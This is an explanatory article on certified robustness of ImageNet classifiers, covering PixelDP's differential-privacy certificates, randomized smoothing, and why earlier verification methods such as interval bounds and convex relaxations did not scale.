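# Certified robustness on ImageNet: PixelDP, randomized smoothing and the choice of noise level

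## What it means to certify an ImageNet classifier

A certified defence is an image classifier with a procedure for proving, one image at a time, that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the classifier's answer. Such proofs first worked on small pictures, such as scans of handwritten digits. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) reported the first certified results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. The paper introduced PixelDP, a method that adds calibrated random noise to a network's computation and averages the outputs. When the first follow-up work appeared later in 2018, PixelDP was still the only method with non-trivial certified bounds on ImageNet, which roughly means proofs covering far more of the test images than guessing would get right.

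The claim comes from a May 2019 revision of that follow-up, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2019). An earlier version had tested only two small datasets. By the time of the revision, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had already posted their own ImageNet results in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, so the claim was true in 2018 but out of date when the revision appeared. Cohen and colleagues support the claim for 2018 by crediting PixelDP with the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They also describe randomized smoothing, their name for the general technique of adding noise and averaging, as the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet.

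### Empirical and certified defences

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for a small change that alters the predicted label. The result often looks identical to the original. Lecuyer and colleagues give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car classify the sign as a yield sign.

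Most early defences were empirical. Their designers changed the network or its training, ran the known attacks against it, and reported how often it still classified images correctly. These defences have a poor record. A later attack broke model distillation, which retrains a network on the outputs of another. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world because every camera movement slightly rotates and rescales the picture, but a different group then built adversarial examples that survive rotation and rescaling. The most successful empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. It had held up as of 2018. In theory, it should use the worst possible perturbation of each training image, but in practice the designer uses the worst one that a particular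 search finds. Cohen and colleagues note that, for any single prediction of an empirically defended network, one can say at most that a specific attack failed to change it.

A certified defence replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof. For a given image $x$ and size $r$, the proof shows that the classifier $f$ satisfies $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of size up to $r$. This guarantee covers attacks within that size that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

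People want to know a classifier's accuracy under the worst possible attack. Running an attack gives an upper bound on that accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack brings a classifier down to 60% and the certificates cover 45% of the test images, the worst-case accuracy is between the two, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which bound is loose. Li and colleagues found such a gap in their early experiments and suggested that a better analysis might raise the proven bound, or stronger attacks might lower the measured accuracy.

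### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, which boils a perturbation down to a single number. A colour image is a list of values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the papers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value, the two common norms are

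$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Changing one value by 1.0 makes both norms 1.0. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1. Guarantees in the two norms therefore differ, and percentages certified under them are not directly comparable. The noise-based ImageNet results are mostly ℓ2 results, and "radius" below means an ℓ2 radius unless the text names another norm.

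ImageNet has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset of small colour photographs on which researchers often test defences. An ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. At the common full resolution of 224×224 pixels, each ImageNet image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. PixelDP's ImageNet classifier took larger images, at 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 values. In this literature, "full resolution" means images of about these two sizes, as opposed to versions of ImageNet that researchers have shrunk to 64×64 to reduce computation.

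To give a feel for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues list changes of about that size, on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Pixels changed | Change to each |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 255 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 8 |

The arithmetic works if "pixel" means a single colour value. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1.0 each, which is already an L2 distance of √3, about 1.7.

Spread evenly over all 150,528 values in the image, a perturbation of length 1.0 moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. Image files only allow whole steps, so an attacker working with stored images could instead move 65,025 values, about 43% of them, by one step each, and nobody would see the change. A perturbation of the same length concentrated in one pixel makes a visible speck. A radius of 1.0 is therefore a real guarantee against the near-invisible perturbations that made adversarial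 examples famous, but it is tiny compared with most differences between two photographs of the same object.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an image is the perturbation size below which the procedure has proved that the classifier's answer stays the same. It is specific to one image and one classifier, so an image that is easy for the classifier may get a large radius, while a borderline image may get none. The radius is a lower bound on robustness, because the answer may also stay the same under larger perturbations that the proof does not cover.

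Researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least $r$.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | correct | 1.20 |
| B | correct | 0.60 |
| C | wrong | 0.90 |
| D | correct | 0.30 |
| E | correct | 0.10 |

At radius 0, only correctness matters. A, B, D and E are classified correctly, so certified accuracy is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy. At radius 0.5, D and E no longer count because their radii are too small, and C fails because its answer is wrong, even though its certified radius is 0.90. Only A and B count, so certified accuracy is 40%. At radius 1.0, only A counts, and certified accuracy is 20%.

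Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so a percentage means little without its radius. Together, they give a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius. For example, Li and colleagues report certified accuracy of at least 51% on handwritten digits for ℓ2 attacks smaller than 1.4, which means that no such attack can push accuracy on those test images below 51%.

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, because a useless classifier can have answers that provably never change. A classifier that calls every photograph a goldfish gives the same answer under any perturbation, so every image has an infinite certified radius, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1% at every radius, the same as guessing. A very accurate network also has a certified accuracy of zero at every positive radius if nobody can prove anything about it. A non-trivial bound is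 therefore a certified accuracy clearly above chance at some positive radius. PixelDP's ImageNet result, 59% for attacks smaller than 0.09, is well above chance, although the radius is small, equivalent to moving one colour value by 23 steps out of 255.

The ImageNet percentages in this field also carry some sampling error. The test set that PixelDP used has 50,000 images, and noise-based methods certify each image by running the network on a very large number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, so the full set would take one machine about 64 days. They certified 500 images. At that sample size, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between such results should be given little weight.

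Certificates are also useful for single images. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest that a system could act only on predictions with a large enough certified radius and pass the others to a person. This works even when the attacker has tampered with the image before the system receives it. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.8 and the attacker could change the original by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region around the received image, so the classifier would give both the same answer. On the five images above, a system that required a radius of at least 0.5 would act on A, B and C and be right on two of the three. Lecuyer and colleagues track this proportion separately, as precision on certified examples.

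### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Noise-based certificates use two classifiers. The base classifier is an ordinary neural network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the most frequent answer. PixelDP averages the network's scores for each class, while later versions count votes. The noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbations it is meant to "drown out", in Cohen and colleagues' phrase. A small shift of the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes, whatever the base classifier is. If the winning class leads by more than that share, no shift of that size can overturn the result, and the size of the lead determines the certified radius. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier,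 and an attacker may still fool the base classifier on a single run. The lead also has to be estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues limit that chance to at most 0.1% per image.

### What a certificate leaves open

An ℓ2 certificate covers only perturbations of small ℓ2 length, and many harmless-looking changes are long. Brightening a whole 224×224 photograph by ten steps out of 255 is a perturbation of length about 15. Covering a black patch of 50×50 pixels with a white sticker changes 7,500 values by 1.0 each, for a length of about 87. Both are far outside a radius of 1.0, so these certificates do not cover the stop-sign sticker often used to introduce the subject, at any noticeable size. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit any norm bound, and they consider only those that do.

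Conversely, Li and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their paper that a large change to a few pixels can have a small ℓ2 length even when it is obvious to a human viewer and changes the image's correct label. In an image of a digit, for example, a few dark pixels may turn one numeral into another. Requiring the same answer over too wide a radius would therefore require a wrong answer on some of the images inside it, which limits how far any ℓ2 certificate should reach.

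A certificate also doesn't show that the classifier's answer is correct. Image C in the table is misclassified, and its certificate proves that the wrong label will stay the same under any change smaller than 0.90. Certified accuracy excludes such cases on a test set, where the correct labels are known. For a new photograph, the correct label is unknown, and the certificate establishes only that all nearby images get the same answer. How often that answer is right has to be estimated from the test set, which is assumed to represent the images the classifier will meet in use, as it is for a classifier with no defence.

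## Why earlier certified defences stopped short of ImageNet (2017 to 2018)

Other certified defences of the time analysed the inside of the network. A network passes an image through a series of layers. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add constants, with a simple nonlinear function between them. This function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The analysis computes which class scores the network could produce under any perturbation up to a given size, and checks that the correct class always scores highest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), another version of the follow-up to PixelDP, states that most such methods give at best a trivial guarantee when the model and dataset are large.

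Cohen and colleagues divide certified defences into exact and conservative methods. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that there is none or gives no result, and it may fail to produce a proof even when the image is safe. Exact methods took too long to run on large networks. Conservative methods were faster, but on large networks they almost never produced a proof unless the designer had trained the network in a way that ruined its accuracy.

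### Exact verification

The ReLU makes exact verification hard. Some ReLUs have inputs that stay positive or stay negative under every allowed perturbation. The rest are undecided, because some perturbations switch them on and others switch them off. Fixing the state of every undecided ReLU makes the whole network linear, and the worst perturbation is then easy to find. But 30 undecided ReLUs have about a billion combinations of states, and each additional one doubles the number.

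Integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If $\hat z$ is the ReLU's input, $z$ its output, and $\ell$ and $u$ the lower and upper limits on $\hat z$, the constraints are

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le u\,a,\qquad z\le \hat z-\ell(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $z=\hat z$, and $a=0$ forces $z=0$. Satisfiability solvers search through the same on-off choices using logical deduction. Both kinds of solver rule out many combinations without examining them, but both still take exponential time in the worst case.

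Cohen and colleagues, citing work by Vincent Tjeng and colleagues, put the limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Even those networks can be verified only if their training has limited what they can express. The first layer of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, outputs 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values for a 224×224 image, about eight times that limit.

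Size was one obstacle, and another was that exact verification depended on special training, even for handwritten digits. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an integer-programming solver ten minutes per image on digit-recognition networks. On a small network trained with verification in mind, the solver timed out on between 3 and 58 of the 10,000 test images, depending on the perturbation size. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, it found only trivial bounds in that time.

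### Convex and semidefinite relaxation

A relaxation drops the requirement that makes the problem hard. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on each undecided ReLU collapse to three linear inequalities:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le \frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

On a graph of output against input, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU curve and some points that a ReLU cannot produce. With $\ell=-1$ and $u=1$, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5. If the correct class still scores highest when the attacker may use these extra points, it also scores highest in the real network. The method is conservative because it can fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust.

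Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built a training method on this triangle. The triangle makes finding the smallest possible lead of the correct class over a rival a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, but solving one for every image and rival class would still take too long. They therefore used the program's dual, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower limit on that lead. A decent solution is enough, and they computed one with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. This computation is fast and differentiable, so training can raise the proven lead directly. On handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.80% of clean images and provably at most 5.82% under any ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1.

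Finding $\ell$ and $u$ for every ReLU takes the most computation. The method sends one vector through the network for each input value, and then one more for each undecided ReLU, starting from that ReLU's layer. A digit image has 784 input values, while a 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528, or 192 times as many, and the photograph's vectors also have to pass through a far larger network. At the first layer, the vectors for one image contain about 2.5 million numbers (10 megabytes) in the digit network, but would contain 120 billion (about 480 gigabytes if stored in full) in ResNet-50.

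Wong and Kolter call this step "completely infeasible" for domains like ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues quote the phrase in their PixelDP paper and correctly apply it to some components of the defence. The original passage is more hopeful than the quotation suggests. Wong and Kolter propose remedies, including random projections, and argue that the method has some chance of working on large networks because, unlike exact solvers, it does not need computation that grows combinatorially. Still, training the digit network took five hours on one graphics card and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

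Six months later, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) used random projections to estimate the ℓ1 norm that the bound requires. This norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a long vector $\nu$. The method multiplies $\nu$ by random vectors drawn from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, without computing every entry of $\nu$. Each product is a Cauchy variable whose spread equals the ℓ1 norm of $\nu$, so the median absolute value of the products estimates the norm. Fifty random vectors were enough for most experiments, and ten were enough for digits. The computation needed for training then grew in proportion to the size of the network rather than its square.

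Wong and colleagues still stopped at CIFAR-10, and in a footnote they acknowledge the "irony" of this, given the word "scaling" in the paper's title. Their largest network had 107,496 hidden units (activations between the input and the output) and took 28 minutes for each pass over the training images. Gowal and colleagues could not get the method to run on their own largest CIFAR-10 network, which had 230,000 hidden units. The random estimate also helps only with training, because a certificate needs a guaranteed bound. Wong and colleagues therefore computed the bound exactly at test time, which again requires one vector per input. They describe an alternative estimator that avoids this, but the resulting bound holds only with high probability.

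In 2018, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues instead fixed the limits on each activation and optimised the dual solution. Li and colleagues credit them with the first non-trivial bound on CIFAR-10. Dvijotham's team had a proven error of 80% for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255, and Wong and colleagues lowered this to 46.1% with a single network. Lecuyer and colleagues saw no evidence that the approach could readily scale to ImageNet.

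Another way to loosen the same problem is a semidefinite relaxation, which represents products of pairs of variables as the entries of a matrix and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. This can capture links between units that the triangle misses by treating each ReLU separately. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used such a relaxation in training, but their analysis covered only fully connected networks with one hidden layer. On digits, they could guarantee an error of at most 35%. Wong and Kolter attributed their own much lower figure largely to being able to use deeper, convolutional networks; on the small networks that both methods could handle, neither was clearly better. A method limited to one hidden layer was unsuitable for ImageNet, where competitive networks had dozens of layers.

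### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest of these methods. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every activation and updates them layer by layer. If the activations entering a layer have midpoints $\mu_{k-1}$ and half-widths $r_{k-1}$, and the layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, then

$$\mu_k=W\mu_{k-1}+b,\qquad r_k=|W|\,r_{k-1},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. On a small digit network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass over the training set, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for the method of Wong and colleagues.

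The intervals widen quickly because their bounds use the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights, each either +0.1 or −0.1, and every input has a half-width of $r$. The unit's half-width is then 100 × 0.1 × $r$ = 10$r$. If every layer looks like this and the ReLUs cut nothing off, the intervals are 100,000 times wider after five layers. If the inputs instead change by independent random amounts with standard deviation $s$, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the unit's output changes with standard deviation $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}\,s=s$. A random perturbation therefore keeps roughly its size through any number of these layers.

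An attacker can achieve the tenfold growth in the first layer by choosing the sign of each pixel change to match the weights, which moves that one unit by 10$r$. In later layers, the calculated growth overstates what an attacker can do. To move a second-layer unit by 100$r$, the attacker would have to use a single image to push 100 first-layer units to their limits, each in the required direction. Those units share pixels and usually require conflicting changes. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how units depend on each other. For example, if two units both output $x$, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to be as large as the full width of the interval for $x$.

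Matthew Mirman and colleagues used richer shapes than boxes, including zonotopes, which keep track of some of the links between units. Gowal and colleagues found that the richer shapes were unnecessary if training could adapt the network to the boxes. Their loss combines the ordinary classification loss with the loss on the worst scores that the intervals allow, and the perturbation size starts at zero and rises slowly during training. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, they used intervals to prove an error of at most 68.44%. An exact solver lowered this bound only to 67.96%, with far more computation. Wong and colleagues' best single network had a proven error of 78.22% at the same perturbation size.

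### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. If every class score has Lipschitz constant $K$ and the correct class leads by a margin $m$, then no perturbation shorter than $m/(2K)$ can change the predicted class. Once $K$ is known, this gives a certificate for every image with almost no extra computation, but it is difficult to find a $K$ small enough to be useful.

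The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For fifty layers, each with constant 2, this bound is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about $4\times10^{-15}$. The smallest change an image file can record, one step out of 255 in a single colour value, is nearly a trillion times larger.

The true constant may be far smaller than the product, because layers may stretch the input in different directions. For example, one layer might double the horizontal coordinate and halve the vertical one, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but together they leave every point where it was, so the pair has a constant of 1. Twenty-five such pairs also have a constant of 1, but the product bound for the fifty layers is about $10^{15}$. Wong and Kolter found that layerwise bounds of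 this kind were typically many orders of magnitude worse than those from their own relaxation.

In 2017, Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, whose training keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1 to limit the product of these constants. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues also used bounds on the global constant, but Cohen and colleagues judge such bounds very loose for expressive networks. A bound on the constant near a given image would be much tighter, but computing that local constant exactly is intractable for general networks. Networks with a tightly controlled global constant did not reach ImageNet until 2023.

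PixelDP only has to bound the sensitivity of the layers before its noise, often just the first one. Lecuyer and colleagues considered adding the noise deeper in the network but advised against it because multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives "looser and looser approximations".

### What a tight bound costs in accuracy

Training can tighten a loose bound, but the interval example shows an obstacle to training an ImageNet network until its bounds are tight. To stop the half-width from growing, the absolute values of the 100 incoming weights must add up to no more than 1, so each weight has to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. A signal made of independent parts then shrinks to a tenth of its size at every layer, and so do the differences the network uses to tell a cat from a dog. The alternative is to keep a few large weights and set the others to zero, but then the unit ignores most of its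 inputs.

Wong and colleagues saw the second outcome. Their loss effectively penalises the ℓ1 norm of the multiplied weights, and an ℓ1 penalty tends to push small weights all the way to zero. They report that many filters, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, became identically zero, even in networks with plenty of capacity. Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fit this account:

| Hidden units | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
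| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,244 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| 62,464 | 19.4% | 16.6% |
| 107,496 | 28.7% | 21.8% |

Using seventeen times as many units raised certified accuracy by one percentage point, and the mid-sized network did worse than the smallest. For comparison, the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the PixelDP paper had 95.5% accuracy. At the smaller perturbation size of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 47.3% with the smallest network to 53.9% with the largest. Wong and colleagues also tried cascades, in which each new network trains only on the images that the previous ones could not certify. At 2/255, a cascade raised certified accuracy to 63.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 68.3% to 64.1%.

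Gowal and colleagues applied interval training to ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, keeping all 1,000 classes. Their network had 1.8 million hidden units, far more than any network in the experiments above. They tested it on 10,000 images against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/255, or one brightness step per colour value, and compared it with networks given either ordinary or adversarial training. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error.

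| Training | Clean images | Under attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0% | none |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | none |
| Interval bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The certified accuracy of 6.13% (a verified error of 93.87%) is about 60 times chance, so the bound is non-trivial, but interval training reduced accuracy on clean images by more than two thirds. The attack column shows that the network's worst-case accuracy was at most 9.12%, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than three percentage points. The proof was therefore reasonably tight, and the low certified accuracy came mainly from the network itself. Adversarial training produced a network that withstood the same attack more than three times as often, but nobody could prove a robustness guarantee for it.

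### Many classes and unsupported layers

A certificate has to show that the correct class scores higher than every other class. CIFAR-10 has nine incorrect classes per image and ImageNet has 999, so a method that bounds each lead separately has to compute 111 times as many bounds per image on ImageNet. Wong and Kolter's dual, for example, needs a separate starting vector for each incorrect class. Interval bounds take little computation per class, but the proof fails if any incorrect class's upper limit exceeds the correct class's lower limit, and ImageNet has many closely related classes.

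Large image networks also contained parts that the early proofs did not handle. According to Li and colleagues, Wong and Kolter's analysis covered only ReLU networks in which each layer feeds the next, and two faster algorithms from 2018 covered only fully connected networks. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections, which carry values past some layers. Wong and colleagues extended the dual analysis to residual networks in 2018.

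Batch normalisation was another obstacle. It rescales each activation using the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. Lecuyer and colleagues name it as one reason why Wong and Kolter's method did not extend to the largest networks. It seems to be the lesser reason, because after training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers and becomes an ordinary linear rescaling. Wong and colleagues handle it that way, while noting that their theory formally excludes the training-time version. The fixed version still complicates Lipschitz bounds, since dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the layer's Lipschitz constant by ten.

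### Was PixelDP really the only one?

The closest rival to PixelDP is Gowal and colleagues' result on 64×64 ImageNet images. They posted their paper in October 2018, a month after the first follow-up to PixelDP, and the ImageNet experiment may date from a later revision. They call their network the first with non-vacuous verifiable bounds on ImageNet, which is wrong if PixelDP counts. The claim can be defended only for deterministic certificates, which are guarantees computed from the network itself, without sampling or any chance of failure. They make no claim about full-resolution ImageNet.

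The two results are also hard to rank because they use different norms, and each guarantee is tiny in the other's norm. A guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of 1/255 implies an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255, about 0.004, compared with PixelDP's 0.09. PixelDP's radius, spread evenly over its 268,203 input values, allows each value to change by less than a twentieth of a brightness step (1/255). However, PixelDP's guarantee covered 59% of the test images, and its classifier was still 68.3% accurate.

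Taken literally, "non-trivial" is also too easy a standard. Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant has a positive certified radius on every image where one class scores strictly higher than the others, but that radius may be only $10^{-15}$. Lecuyer and colleagues mention earlier lower bounds by Jonathan Peck and colleagues that scale to large networks, but these are layerwise bounds of the kind Wong and Kolter found very loose. A sensible minimum is an ℓ2 radius of 1/255. Below that, no other stored image lies within the certified region, so the certificate rules out no attack on image files. PixelDP's radius is 23 times this minimum.

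CLEVER, a robustness score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, also runs on large networks. It samples points around an image, measures how steeply the class scores change at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest change anywhere in the region, which is the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the predicted class's lead by that estimate gives a radius. Lecuyer and colleagues object that the method offers no scalable way to train a robust network. A more basic problem is that an estimated constant doesn't guarantee the radius. The steepest point may lie in an area so small that no sample lands there, and then the estimate is too low and the radius too large. PixelDP also relies on random samples, but it uses them to estimate an average of scores between 0 and 1, and standard statistics can bound the error of such an average for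 any network.

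## PixelDP and the first certified bounds on ImageNet (2018)

PixelDP's proof is based on differential privacy, a theory for publishing statistics about a confidential database without exposing anyone's record. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that the same mathematics limits how much a small change to an image can change a classifier's average scores, for any network.

### Differential privacy

If a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease, anyone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the count. If the true count is 413 if the last patient has the disease and 412 if not, and the noise usually shifts the answer by ten or more, then a published figure of 418 is almost equally likely in both cases, so readers learn very little about that patient.

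The formal definition compares two databases $d$ and $d'$ that are at most a distance of 1 apart, which usually means that they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(A(d)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,P(A(d')\in S)+\delta.$$

The parameter $\epsilon$ limits the factor by which a probability can change. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome with a probability of 30% on one database has a probability between 27% and 33% on the other. With $\epsilon=1$, the factor is 2.72, and the probability on the other database could be as low as 11%.

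The parameter $\delta$ is a small additive allowance, needed because the noise is Gaussian. Two bell curves with slightly different centres have similar heights near the middle, but the ratio of their heights grows without limit in the tails. No finite $\epsilon$ bounds this ratio everywhere, so $\delta$ has to account for the tails.

### Pixels as records

PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The algorithm $A$ is the network with noise added to its computation, and it outputs the class scores. An attacker who alters a few pixels is changing a few records, and differential privacy limits how much this can change the distribution of the scores. The definition also works with other distances, so replacing "differ in one record" with "lie within an ℓ2 distance of $L$" covers attacks that change every pixel slightly.

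An attacker wants a tiny change in the input to cause a large change in the output, but a differentially private algorithm's output barely depends on tiny changes in its input. PixelDP uses this property to resist attacks, and nothing about the image has to be secret. Private training is a separate use of the theory that protects the people whose data a network learned from, and PixelDP does not give its training images that protection.

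### From stable averages to a certificate

Let $A_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ in one noisy run on image $x$. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]$, where the expectation is over the noise.

The definition of differential privacy is about probabilities, so the proof first has to turn it into a statement about averages. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold $t$, the probability of exceeding $t$:

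$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]=\int_0^1 P(A_k(x)>t)\,dt.$$

Exceeding $t$ is an event about the output, so the privacy inequality applies at every threshold. Integrating it gives, for every image $x'$ within distance $L$ of $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')]+\delta.$$

The inequality also holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped. Now let $k$ be the winning class on $x$ and $i$ any rival. One direction gives the lowest average to which an attacker can push the winner, and the other gives the highest average to which they can push the rival:

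$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')]\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]-\delta}{e^{\epsilon}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A_i(x')]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+\delta.$$

The prediction cannot change if the winner's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit. Multiplying through by $e^{\epsilon}$ gives PixelDP's robustness condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]>e^{2\epsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta.$$

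The factor is $e^{2\epsilon}$ rather than $e^{\epsilon}$ because the proof accounts for an attacker lowering the winner's score and raising the runner-up's at the same time. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the winner's average score must exceed 7.39 times the runner-up's, plus 0.186. If the runner-up averages 0.05, the winner must exceed 0.555. If the runner-up averages 0.10, the winner must exceed 0.925, which is impossible because the two scores would add up to more than 1.

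The robustness condition already accounts for $\delta$. A score cannot exceed 1, so an event of probability $\delta$ can change an average score by at most $\delta$. The certificate would therefore be certain if the averages were exact, even though people in privacy work often think of $\delta$ as the probability that the guarantee fails.

### How much noise

The noise needed depends on how strongly a change to the image affects the values to which the noise is added. Let $g$ be the part of the network before the noise. Its sensitivity for ℓ2 attacks is

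$$\Delta=\max_{x\ne x'}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

which is the Lipschitz constant of the previous section, but only for the layers before the noise. A standard result in differential privacy then says that Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\frac{\Delta L}{\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon\le 1,$$

makes the noisy values $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private for changes of size up to $L$. Doubling $L$ or $\Delta$ doubles the noise required. If the noise stays the same and $L$ doubles, $\epsilon$ doubles instead, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

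For their ImageNet networks, Lecuyer and colleagues set $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ and kept $\Delta$ at or below 1. The square root is then 2.54, so a network built for $L=0.1$ has $\sigma\approx0.25$. If added directly to the image, this noise would typically change each colour value by about 65 brightness steps out of 255. An attack of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by less than a thousandth of that amount.

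PixelDP can also use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. It suits attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm and needs no $\delta$. On CIFAR-10, a Laplace network built for $L=0.1$ had 73% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.19, compared with 65.4% for the Gaussian version. With more noise, the Gaussian version did slightly better.

### The search for the largest radius

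The value of $L$ used to set the noise does not limit the certificate to that size. Once the network is built, $\sigma$ is fixed, and the noise formula can be solved for the radius:

$$L=\frac{\sigma\,\epsilon}{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}.$$

For each image, PixelDP searches for the largest $L$ that satisfies this formula, the limit $\epsilon\le1$ and the robustness condition. Raising $\epsilon$ or $\delta$ increases both $L$ and the lead required for the winner. The table shows the best combination of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for some example scores at $\sigma=0.25$ and $\Delta=1$, assuming the averages are known exactly.

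| Winner's average | Runner-up's average | Best ε | Best δ | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.145 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

The bound multiplies the runner-up's score, so one high-scoring competitor reduces the certified radius more than many low-scoring ones. A top class at 0.50 with every other class at or below 0.05 gets a larger radius than a top class at 0.80 with one other class at 0.20. This helps on ImageNet when a network spreads the remaining score over many of the 1,000 classes, but it hurts when two similar dog breeds share nearly all of the total score.

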